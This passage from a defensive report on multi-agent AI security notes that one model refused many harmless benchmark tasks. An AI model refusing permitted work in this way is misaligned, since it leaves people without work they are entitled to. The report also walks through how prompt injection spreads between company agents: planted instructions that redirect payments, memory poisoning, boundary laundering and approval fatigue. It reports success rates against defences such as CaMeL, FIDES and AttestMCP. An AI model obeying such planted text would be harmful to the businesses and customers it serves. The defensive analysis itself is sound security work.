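The studies in the table measured different things, so their figures don't show OAuth use rising to 30% and then collapsing. Skverer counted published programs, many of which may never run on the internet, and some of the credentials may give the server access to the service behind it rather than authenticate its callers. Padilla's 92% without OAuth includes servers that use other kinds of token, so not all of them are open. Padilla also tested only 414 of the 640 servers found, and servers that a stranger can test may be less likely to use OAuth. Zhou and colleagues' 41% is the best available estimate of the share of servers that let anyone in, although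 it covers only servers that two search engines had indexed.

Padilla also reports 687 tools that can run system commands without access controls. Censys gives the same number for services that offer control of a system, although it scanned a much larger group of servers. The match may be a coincidence, but the figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Many of the open servers are probably harmless. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection, and most were tests or demonstrations. But one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 of a company's customer records. Padilla found that 42% of confirmed servers had disappeared three days later, which also suggests many are short-lived experiments.

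A server can use OAuth and still implement it incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth in detail and found at least one flaw in every one. In 114 of them, anyone could register a client with any return address, so an attacker who got a user to approve access could receive the user's authorization code. The researchers chose servers that supported automatic registration and that they could test from outside, so the results can't be generalized to all 2,428 servers where they found OAuth.

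The most worrying open servers for contagion may be those that store text for agents. Censys counted 642 services that provide agent memory. If one of them accepts text from strangers, an attacker can write an instruction into an agent's memory without a product sheet, an email or a stolen password. Requiring a login would close that route, but an agent with a valid login could still save the same instruction after reading it somewhere else.

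## How can delegated authority be limited at each step?

Authentication lets the carrier verify whose agent sent a booking, but it doesn't limit what the agent may ask for. Capability scoping sets that limit by restricting an agent to the actions, resources and time period that a task needs. It can make a successful injection much less harmful, though it does little to keep the injected instruction from reaching the next agent.

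Many agents have far wider permissions than their tasks require, often through keys that last for months. A stolen key keeps working until someone notices and replaces it, as Doerrfeld points out in *7 Common MCP Security Flaws and Vulnerabilities* (2026). An attacker can also misuse a key without stealing it. If the supplier's quoting agent has a key to the whole email and order system, an instruction injected into a product sheet can make the agent use any part of that system. A token that covers one quote and expires within an hour would give the attacker much less access.

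### Asking a server for a narrower token

OAuth divides access into scopes, which are named permissions such as "read orders". When one agent delegates to another, an extension called token exchange can produce a new token for the task. The agent sends the authorization server its own credential and the user's token. The server returns a token that names the user and the agent separately, according to *AI Identity* (2026). If the work passes to further agents, the token can contain a nested list of every party that acted.

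Both *HDP* (2026) and *Bounded Agents* (2026) describe the nested list as part of the token exchange standard, so *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), which proposes a rival system, goes too far in claiming that token exchange keeps no record of the original chain. *Bounded Agents* points out that recording a chain doesn't narrow the permissions passed along it. An agent can ask the server for a token with fewer permissions, but nothing in the original grant forces each step to be narrower than the last. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds that OAuth was never designed to handle chains of delegation efficiently, and that the version MCP uses leaves delegation and scopes unchanged.

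Delegated authority is harder to limit when a request crosses company boundaries. According to *AI Identity*, no production-ready standard lets every service in a chain trace a request back to the person who started it, and services lack a shared vocabulary for comparing scopes. If the retailer grants "purchase supplies" and the supplier asks the carrier to "book freight", the carrier's software can't determine whether the second permission is narrower than the first.

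Another approach is to tie a token to a single transaction. Transaction Tokens for Agents, an individual draft submitted to the IETF, describes tokens that carry the user's and agent's identities along with one request as it passes between services. Prakash notes that these tokens are meant for use within one organization's systems and don't narrow authority at each step.

### Tokens that each holder can narrow

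Attenuation means passing on authority in a form that the receiver can narrow but never widen. Macaroons, a type of token introduced in 2014, allow this without a server call at every step.

Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent may buy up to 500 euros of paper this week, including delivery. It gives the supplier's agent a token for this amount. The supplier's agent then narrows the token to one shipment and 60 euros for the carrier's agent. The retailer's payment service can enforce both limits with a chain of codes, using the construction that Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, apply to agents:

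*s*₀ = HMAC(secret, "order 123")

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "paper and delivery, up to 500 euros, this week")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "one shipment, up to 60 euros")

HMAC is a standard function that turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can recover the key from the code.

1. The payment service computes *s*₀ and *s*₁. It gives the purchasing agent the first two texts and *s*₁, and the purchasing agent passes them to the supplier's agent.
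2. The supplier's agent adds the third text and computes *s*₂. It gives the carrier's agent all three texts and *s*₂, but keeps *s*₁.
3. When the carrier's agent asks for payment, the payment service recomputes the chain from its secret. It pays only if the result matches *s*₂ and the request meets every restriction.

To remove the 60-euro limit, the carrier's agent would need *s*₁, which it can't work out from *s*₂. Adding "up to 400 euros" wouldn't help, because the payment would still have to stay within the 60-euro limit.

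But the chain doesn't force the supplier's agent to narrow anything. Whoever holds a macaroon can use it, so an injected instruction could make the supplier's agent hand over its own 500-euro token. Ordinary software that the model can't control should therefore do the narrowing. Veski and colleagues design their system this way, and assume that the agents' code is trustworthy even when their models are unreliable.

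Macaroons are also awkward to use between companies, because checking one requires the secret, which could also be used to forge new tokens. The carrier would have to ask the retailer's service to check the token or be trusted with the secret. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures, so the carrier could check a token without being able to create one in the retailer's name. A macaroon also doesn't have to record who added each restriction. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes keeping the chain of delegators as well, so a company's rules can depend on who delegated to whom.

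### Tests of the new tokens

Prakash built a token system called AIP for MCP and A2A. An agent sends the token in a header with each MCP call, or in the description of an A2A task. For delegation over several steps, AIP uses Biscuit tokens. The first block sets the permitted tools, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates adds a block signed with its own key, and the receiving software rejects any block that would widen the permissions.

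In a test where one Gemini 2.5 Flash agent delegated to another, AIP added about 2.4 milliseconds to tasks that averaged 2.7 seconds. Checking a token with five delegations took less than a millisecond. Veski and colleagues chose macaroons partly because Biscuit tokens are larger and slower to process, but at these speeds the difference probably matters little to a retailer that orders paper.

In one comparison with token exchange, macaroons made narrowing a token 30 times faster and cut network traffic to as little as a third. The services tested still contact a central server to check a token, and the comparison assumes that all the agents operate within a single network. The speed gain is therefore little evidence of how macaroons would perform in a chain of three companies with separate servers.

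AIP also rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's security test, which repeated six kinds of attack 100 times each. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds, but not delegation beyond the permitted depth or delegation without a stated reason. Prakash designed both the system and the attacks, and repeating an attack against fixed rules adds little evidence. More importantly, the test didn't include injected instructions that stay within the agent's permissions, and Prakash states that tokens can't prevent the harm these cause.

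### What the 500-euro limit stops

The table shows what happens if a planted instruction reaches each of the three agents in turn and asks for 400 euros, the retailer's customer list or a forwarded message.

| Injected request | Retailer's purchasing agent | Supplier's quoting agent | Carrier's booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 400 euros of the retailer's money | Allowed for paper or delivery, if enough of the 500 euros is left | Allowed for paper or delivery, if enough of the 500 euros is left | Refused, because the limit is 60 euros |
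| Fetch the retailer's customer list | The token doesn't allow it, but a separate login to the database might | Refused, because the token covers only purchases | Refused, because the token covers only one shipment |
| Forward this message to another agent | The token doesn't stop it | The token doesn't stop it | The token doesn't stop it |

The refusals hold even if the model treats the instruction as genuine. But the first row also shows how much harm a sensible limit can still allow. The supplier's agent could charge the retailer 400 euros for paper nobody needs, or send the paper to the attacker's address. The retailer could add the delivery address and quantity to the token, which would stop more attacks but also block honest orders whenever those details changed.

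The retailer's token also protects only the retailer. The supplier's agent may have access to the supplier's customer list, and an injected request for that list wouldn't involve the retailer's token, so the supplier has to restrict its agent separately.

### Small payments and risky combinations

Payments that are each within their limit can still add up to more than the original grant allows. If the supplier's agent issued nine tokens for 60 euros each, the carrier could charge 540 euros in total. To prevent this, the payment service would have to keep a record of what it had already paid under that grant. AIP's spending limits apply to each token separately, so other software has to add up the spending.

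*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) addresses the case where two agents hold the same narrow permission but only enough money remains for one of them. Narrower permissions alone can't settle which agent may spend it, because both agents' tokens are valid. The paper proposes tracking which agent owns each part of the remaining budget.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. *Bounded Agents* explains that a token that allows an agent to read documents and send email doesn't forbid it from emailing a confidential document to a stranger. Separating the two permissions would help, but the quoting agent needs to both read prices and send them to customers. Preventing it from sending the wrong prices requires tracking where the data came from and where it is going.

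### What a signed payment mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies similar limits to purchases through mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorized. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is now using it as a basis for agent payment standards. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment of AP2 to study, so they built a test system for their paper, *Beyond the Mandate*.

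AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires two mandates for a purchase. A checkout mandate shows the merchant which purchase the agent may make, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies what the agent may pay. Both contain a fingerprint of the merchant's signed checkout, so nobody can use the payment approval for a different cart.

If the user is present, they see the finished cart and approve it on a trusted screen that no language model controls. If the user will be away, they approve an "open" mandate containing limits. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for one purchase, and the merchant and payment companies check it against the limits. The retailer could name the supplier as the only permitted payee, list acceptable kinds of paper, and set a date range and a total budget of 500 euros. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires whoever checks the budget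 to add up earlier payments, which would prevent several small purchases from together exceeding it.

This would stop an injected request to spend 400 euros on gift cards, but not one to buy 400 euros of acceptable paper. AP2 also doesn't yet cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, so the supplier's agent couldn't use AP2 to narrow the grant to 60 euros for the carrier.

A valid mandate is good evidence that someone approved a cart or a set of limits and that nobody altered them afterwards, but it doesn't show why the agent chose the product. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of AP2's first version, argues that mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that leads to it. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* partly accepts this. It assumes nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and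 relies on limits to contain the damage.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested three attacks that use text controlled by a merchant. On the Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use by default, an instruction to fetch another user's payment details worked in 90% of trials. Instructions that made the cart differ from what the user had seen worked in 56%. In the third attack, a single factual claim about stock or a product's origins led the agent to choose a more expensive item in 73.3% of trials. The claim contained no instruction for a model to recognize and refuse, and the cart matched the merchant's listing exactly.

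The first attack happens before a cart exists, so no mandate can prevent it. Limits in a mandate could reduce the cost of the third attack, but one of AP2's two sample shopping agents creates mandates without limits. That agent is for users who are present to approve the cart, who would see the higher price but might not see the cheaper item that the agent passed over.

### Who chooses the limits, and who reads them?

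Someone has to turn a request such as "restock the office" into a list of permissions. If the agent's own model does this, the list may include more permissions than the task needs, either to avoid failing halfway or because the model has read an injected instruction. In AP2, the shopping agent drafts the limits and the user approves them. The user's signature proves that they accepted the limits, which may still be broader than the task requires.

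In Veski and colleagues' system, a central server chooses the permissions before the agents start work, so text that an agent reads later can't add any. The server chooses by comparing the user's request with descriptions of everything the user may do. With more than 3,100 possible operations, the system retrieved the right permissions for over 90% of requests and removed 99.5% of the unnecessary permissions that agents would have had with the user's full access. But if a user had 3,100 unnecessary permissions, the remaining 0.5% would be about 15. The remaining risk depends on whether those 15 include permissions such as sending email or deleting records.

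A company can ask a person to approve anything outside the usual limits, but this works only if the person reads the request. An employee who approves 50 correct orders a day may well approve the 51st without checking the address. Others may avoid the requests, like the OpenClaw user who went back to an older version after complaining about the time approvals took. An injected instruction could also make an agent submit many harmless requests first, so that the harmful one arrives after the person has stopped paying attention.

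Louck and colleagues propose a defence that checks the cart against the listing and ties each lookup of payment details to the session that requested it. These checks blocked the first two attacks without blocking any legitimate purchases. For the third attack, the defence asks the user to confirm spending that their original request didn't authorize. Stating a budget in advance can spare the user these confirmations, although a needlessly expensive item within that budget would presumably still get through.

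### A policy check at every service

A company can send all its agents' requests through one gateway that checks permissions. Michael Schwartz, head of the identity software company Gluu, argued at a 2026 MCP conference that this means everything behind the gateway is trusted. According to Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through*, he wants each service to have its own policy engine, a program that decides whether to allow a request under the company's rules.

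In the supplier's case, the gateway might correctly admit a request for a paper quote. The quoting agent then reads the planted product sheet and requests the customer list from the database. If the database accepts every request from inside the company, the gateway has not protected it. A separate check at the database could refuse the request because preparing a quote doesn't require the whole list. That check would depend on the agent's current task, which a narrow token could identify but a general company login could not.

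A gateway is still useful for controlling which tools agents can use, as Doerrfeld recommends, and a company can run both kinds of check. Running both means maintaining more rules and reading more records, since every policy engine keeps its own log of decisions. Schwartz suggests writing the rules in Cedar, a policy language that software can analyze, which might help a company find contradictions in them before an attacker does. AP2 already divides the work in a similar way, with the merchant checking the purchase and the payment companies checking the payment.

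### The permission to send messages

The instruction can still spread even if all of these checks work. The supplier's agent has to write to the carrier to arrange a delivery, so a permission check would allow the message as coming from an authorized agent to a known partner. For example, agents still passed on AgentWorm when a security setting stopped them from running its payloads.

AIP's limit on delegation doesn't solve this either. If the retailer's token permits only one delegation, the carrier's agent can't pass the retailer's authority to a haulage firm. But it can still send the firm a message containing the planted instruction, and the firm's agent can act on it with the firm's own authority.

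The supplier can restrict whom its agent contacts. If the quoting agent may write only to the retailer and the carrier while it handles the paper order, it can't forward the instruction directly to the supplier's other customers during that task. But the carrier's agent serves many customers, and it needs permission to write to each of them at some point.

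## How can an agent keep outside text from acting as an instruction?

Permission limits don't stop the carrier's agent from passing on a planted instruction, so it matters whether the agent follows it. The simplest defences rely on a model to recognize text it shouldn't obey. Others use ordinary software to control what outside text can affect, even when the model mistakes that text for a legitimate instruction.

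The quote for the 400 garden chairs is a useful test of each defence. Suppose it contains a price, a delivery date and an instruction, planted in the product sheet, to pay into a different bank account. The retailer's purchasing agent needs the price and the date but should ignore the instruction.

### Warnings and filters

The retailer can add a warning to its agent's standing instructions to treat quotes only as information and not follow any orders in them. Its software can also mark where outside text begins and ends, a technique called spotlighting, or repeat the employee's request after the quote. These measures help the model recognize which text to obey, but they can't force it to ignore the rest. In the AgentWorm tests, the attack still succeeded in 37% of trials with the most explicit warning.

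A filter is a separate program, often a language model, that reads the quote before the agent does and removes or blocks anything that looks like an injected instruction. This quote would be hard to judge because suppliers do change banks, and a genuine notice of new payment details looks much the same.

Attackers who revise their text after each failure can still get past many filters and even the most resistant models tested, as Ma, Li and colleagues found in *AutoDojo* (2026) and Kurakin, Karande and colleagues found in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). Even a low failure rate leaves an agent exposed when an attacker can keep trying. Willison calls 99% detection a failing grade in security in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 0.5%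 of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of 13 models. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Ordinary code can do better when programmers can specify exactly what it should look for. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a code check on the model's replies let no secrets out in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The retailer's software could likewise compare the account in each payment with the supplier's account on file, so no model would have to decide whether the quote was suspicious.

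### CaMeL: a plan made before the quote arrives

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, doesn't try to detect the planted sentence. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two models, one that plans and one that reads. For the garden chairs, it would work like this:

1. The planning model receives the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside text. It writes a short program that asks the supplier for a quote, extracts the price and, if the price is within budget, orders and pays.
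2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the quote, which the planning model never sees.
3. The reading model, which has no tools, extracts the price from the quote.
4. The software labels the price as coming from the quote. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the retailer's rules.

The planted sentence reaches only the reading model. Even if that model obeys the sentence, it can't make a payment because it can only return a value to the program. But if the program takes the account number from the quote, the model could return the attacker's number. Willison's original design had this weakness. CaMeL addresses it by labeling the account number as coming from the quote, so a rule that allows payments only to accounts in the retailer's own records would stop the payment or send it to an employee for approval.

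False information is harder to stop than an added instruction. If the attacker changes the price instead of adding a sentence, the program runs as planned but with the wrong number. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested such attacks on agents running GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without an added defence and 23.1% of the time against CaMeL. IsolateGPT, which also plans before it reads, reduced the rate only to 40.7%.

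CaMeL also treats tool descriptions as trusted, because the planning model has to read them to write its program. A poisoned description would therefore reach the planning model directly, even though CaMeL keeps that model from reading the quote.

### What CaMeL costs

The developers of two rival systems have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, travel booking and Slack. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%), compared with 59 for SecureClaw. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which also used a related benchmark, found that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks and completed 31.0% of tasks. Each run took 26.6 seconds, about six times as long as with Agent-Sentry. Both teams had an interest in CaMeL looking impractical, but their completion figures are close.

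Newer models lose less performance when they use CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) applied it to every agent in a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. The share of tasks completed fell from 87.5% to 82.1% with GPT-5.5, and from 64.3% to 20.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The researchers first had to add the exact format of each tool's results to the tool's description, because the planning model writes code to handle those results before it sees any.

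Most of the failures happened because the agent committed to a plan too early. If the supplier replies that the chairs are out of stock and offers a similar model, an ordinary agent can ask for the new model's price, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for that reply. Long tasks also need much longer programs. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), programs for agents that operate a computer averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and about 5 calls on AgentDojo.

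Vague requests are a harder case. If an employee tells the agent to "deal with the supplier's message", the message determines what needs doing, so the agent can't plan everything before reading it. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded considerably more often when the user left the choice of action to outside text.

Someone also has to write and maintain CaMeL's rules. In a passage Willison quotes, CaMeL's developers say that prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved" and warn that users may tire of approving actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test in which the attacker knows the rules and adapts to them, and notes that nobody yet knows whether CaMeL and similar systems would pass a strong version of the test.

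### FIDES: labels that limit the next action

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the agent plan one step at a time. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether it comes from a trusted source and one for who may read it.

Combining data also combines their labels. A summary based on the retailer's stock list and the supplier's quote is untrusted because one of those sources is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both.

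When the quote arrives, FIDES stores the untrusted text under a name such as "quote 1" and shows the agent only the name. The agent can file or forward the quote without reading it, or have an isolated model extract the price. If the agent opens the quote itself, FIDES treats the agent's whole conversation as untrusted and refuses any payment it requests, so the planted sentence can't cause a payment even if it fools the model.

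In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an agent without checks. None succeeded once FIDES enforced the labels. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues examined them by hand and concluded that none was a real breach.

An ordinary agent with the same checks also stopped every attack, so FIDES's main benefit is that it completes more tasks under those checks. The table shows the share of tasks each version completed when there was no attack.

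| Agent in Costa and colleagues' tests | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four areas, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with checks and 84% for the same agent without them. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised completion of travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Some failures were intended, since many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent.

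The security result depends on correct labels, and the test made labelling easy. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real retailer doesn't know in advance where an attacker will write. If it labels its own product database as trusted and an outsider's text gets in, FIDES will pass that text to the agent as trusted. FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it has the same gap as CaMeL. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) builds on the same labels and rules.

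### Fixed formats in place of free text

The retailer could also require suppliers to send quotes as a form with a product code, a price, a currency and a delivery date. The retailer's software would reject anything else, including the planted sentence. A2A messages can contain structured data, so two companies could agree on such a form without changing the protocol.

Costa and colleagues describe a version of this idea for use inside an agent. An isolated model reads the untrusted text but can answer only "yes" or "no", or choose from a fixed list. A yes-or-no answer contains one bit of information, too little to hold an instruction. The retailer's rules might therefore let the agent place an order if the isolated model answers "yes" when asked whether the price is within budget, even though the answer came from untrusted text.

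An attacker can still make the answer wrong. Many small answers can also convey a lot of information together, since 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. The form has a similar weakness, because a false price or date can still be in the correct format. A free-text field such as "comments" would let the planted sentence through.

Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their tests because most of AgentDojo's tasks didn't need them, so they report no attack or completion rates for this measure. Its main drawback is inflexibility, since a supplier can't use the form to explain that the chairs need assembly unless someone thought to include that field. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers from organizations including IBM, Google and Microsoft who deliberately accept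 this kind of trade-off. Their designs make agents safer by preventing them from "solving arbitrary tasks". This restriction may suit a purchasing agent that sends the same kind of order every week.

### A separate context for each partner

Suppose the purchasing agent compares quotes from three suppliers in one conversation. The planted sentence in one quote could lead the agent to reject the other two or reveal their prices to a competitor. If the retailer's software starts a new conversation for each supplier, the poisoned quote can affect only the dealings with the supplier that sent it. The software would then pass only the prices and dates to a separate conversation for comparison.

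This limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, because the conversation with the poisoned quote might still lead to a payment to the wrong account. It also works only if the conversations don't share a memory. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that an agent called by several others could start afresh for each caller, and they warn against carrying earlier exchanges into later calls, since those exchanges may contain outside text. Similarly, sandboxes discarded AgentWorm's changes to an agent's files.

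Yildirim and Kultekin recommend separating contexts to stop injected instructions from spreading between agents, but give no figures for how well it works. The closest measurements come from Maloyan and Namiot, who tested isolation between MCP servers as part of their proposed extension, AttestMCP.

### AttestMCP: several measures at once

AttestMCP, which Maloyan and Namiot proposed in January 2026, adds four main protections to MCP:

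- **Certificates** state which kinds of feature a server may offer, such as tools or resources.
- **Authenticated messages** contain a code that shows which server sent them, with a time and a one-time number so that nobody can resend an old message.
- **Origin tags** mark a server's sampling requests, so the host can distinguish them from the user's own prompts.
- **Isolation** prevents data from moving between servers unless the user allows it.

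If the poisoned quote comes through the supplier's MCP server, the certificate and message code are valid because the supplier's server sent it. The origin tag doesn't apply, since a quote isn't a sampling request. The remaining defense is isolation, which would require an employee's approval before anything from the supplier's server reached the payment server.

Maloyan and Namiot report that AttestMCP reduced the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. The rate fell from 67.2% to 11.3% for attacks through sampling, and from 52.1% to 14.2% for attacks through a tool's result. The security checks took little time, with a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 once the software had stored a server's certificate. Isolation was a much bigger drawback because it stopped agents from finishing some of their work.

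| Isolation between servers | Success of cross-server attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in standard MCP | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User approves each transfer | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Strict, with no transfers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

User approval is the default in AttestMCP, but the 8.7% that the paper reports for AttestMCP is the figure for strict isolation. A company using the default settings should expect a figure closer to 31.7%. The overall rate of 12.4% includes the cross-server attacks, so it is probably too low for the default as well.

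Even 31.7% may be optimistic, because Maloyan and Namiot assume that users read every approval request carefully. They also didn't test attackers who try to get around AttestMCP.

The four measures were tested together, so it is hard to know which ones helped. The paper acknowledges that AttestMCP can't deal with a properly certified server that supplies malicious content, and that no protocol can fully prevent injections in legitimate documents. Yet the success rate of such injections fell from 47.8% to 18.4%. Certificates and message codes don't change a document's content, so isolation may explain most of the drop. Tests with one measure switched off at a time would show whether a company could skip the certificates and still get most of the benefit.

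### How protected agents can still infect each other

CaMeL and FIDES track text inside one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested what happens when several agents, each protected by CaMeL, work together. They asked a coordinating agent to send a coworker a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

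The coordinating and database agents followed their plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary inside its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its planning model read the planted instruction and added an email to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. They also prove that any system of this kind with at least two agents and one source of untrusted text is vulnerable if users can make ordinary requests that pass one tool's results to another.

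One solution, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into two parts. One part contains instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads. The other contains data that the planning model never sees, along with labels showing where the data came from. Before the message can be delivered, the sending agent's software checks that the instructions contain no tool results.

The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents, with 949 attacks per model. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the individually protected agents involved boundary laundering. The table shows how the protection affected performance on ordinary tasks.

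| Model in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests | Attack success without CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

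The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% is only about nine attacks across all five models. The demonstration with the job applicants is better evidence than this average that the gap matters. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, which may only mean that the benchmark's fixed attacks are too easy for it. Claude Fable 5's completion rates are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks. On the tasks it didn't refuse, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version.

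Multi-CaMeL also inherits a flaw from CaMeL's software, which can miss indirect influence. If a program uses the quote to choose between standard and express delivery, the chosen option may keep a trusted label even though the quote determined it.

### Labels at the company border

When the supplier's agent reads the planted product sheet, its software can label the text as untrusted. If the agent then copies part of the sheet into a quote, the retailer receives the text without that label. Nothing in the A2A message shows which words came from the price list and which came from a document that outsiders can edit.

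The retailer can handle a quote without the supplier's labels by treating the whole quote as untrusted. CaMeL and FIDES would both allow this without the supplier's help. The carrier can't treat a booking the same way, because its agent is supposed to act on requests.

Labels would be most useful for such requests. With something like multi-CaMeL, the supplier's message would have "book a truck" in its instructions and the delivery address in its data, with a label showing that the address came from a product sheet. The carrier could have a rule that accepts addresses from the supplier's order system but requires a phone call for any other source. The truck would then stay in the depot instead of going to the wrong address, even though that address looks ordinary.

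Peters-Gill and colleagues tested only agents arranged in a tree, where each agent takes orders from only one other agent. They left for future work the case where agents deal with each other as equals, as companies usually do. AttestMCP's origin tags cover less, because they identify the server behind a sampling request but not the source of the text inside a tool's result. Two companies could put instructions and labelled data in separate parts of an A2A message, but they would have to agree on what the labels mean. The supplier, for example, might label any file in a shared folder "trusted".

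The carrier also needs a reason to believe the labels. In multi-CaMeL, the sending agent's software enforces the separation, and the carrier can't inspect the supplier's software. A hostile supplier could label anything as trusted, and an honest one might have set up its labels badly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* lists forged labels among the attacks its proposed test should cover. As with an agent card, a digital signature would show who attached the label but not whether the label was correct. An outside audit of the supplier's software would give the carrier better grounds for trust, but only until the supplier changed it.

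Until the carrier has reason to trust the labels, it can ignore them and confirm every new delivery address by phone. This would catch the attacker's address, but it would also require a call for every legitimate change.
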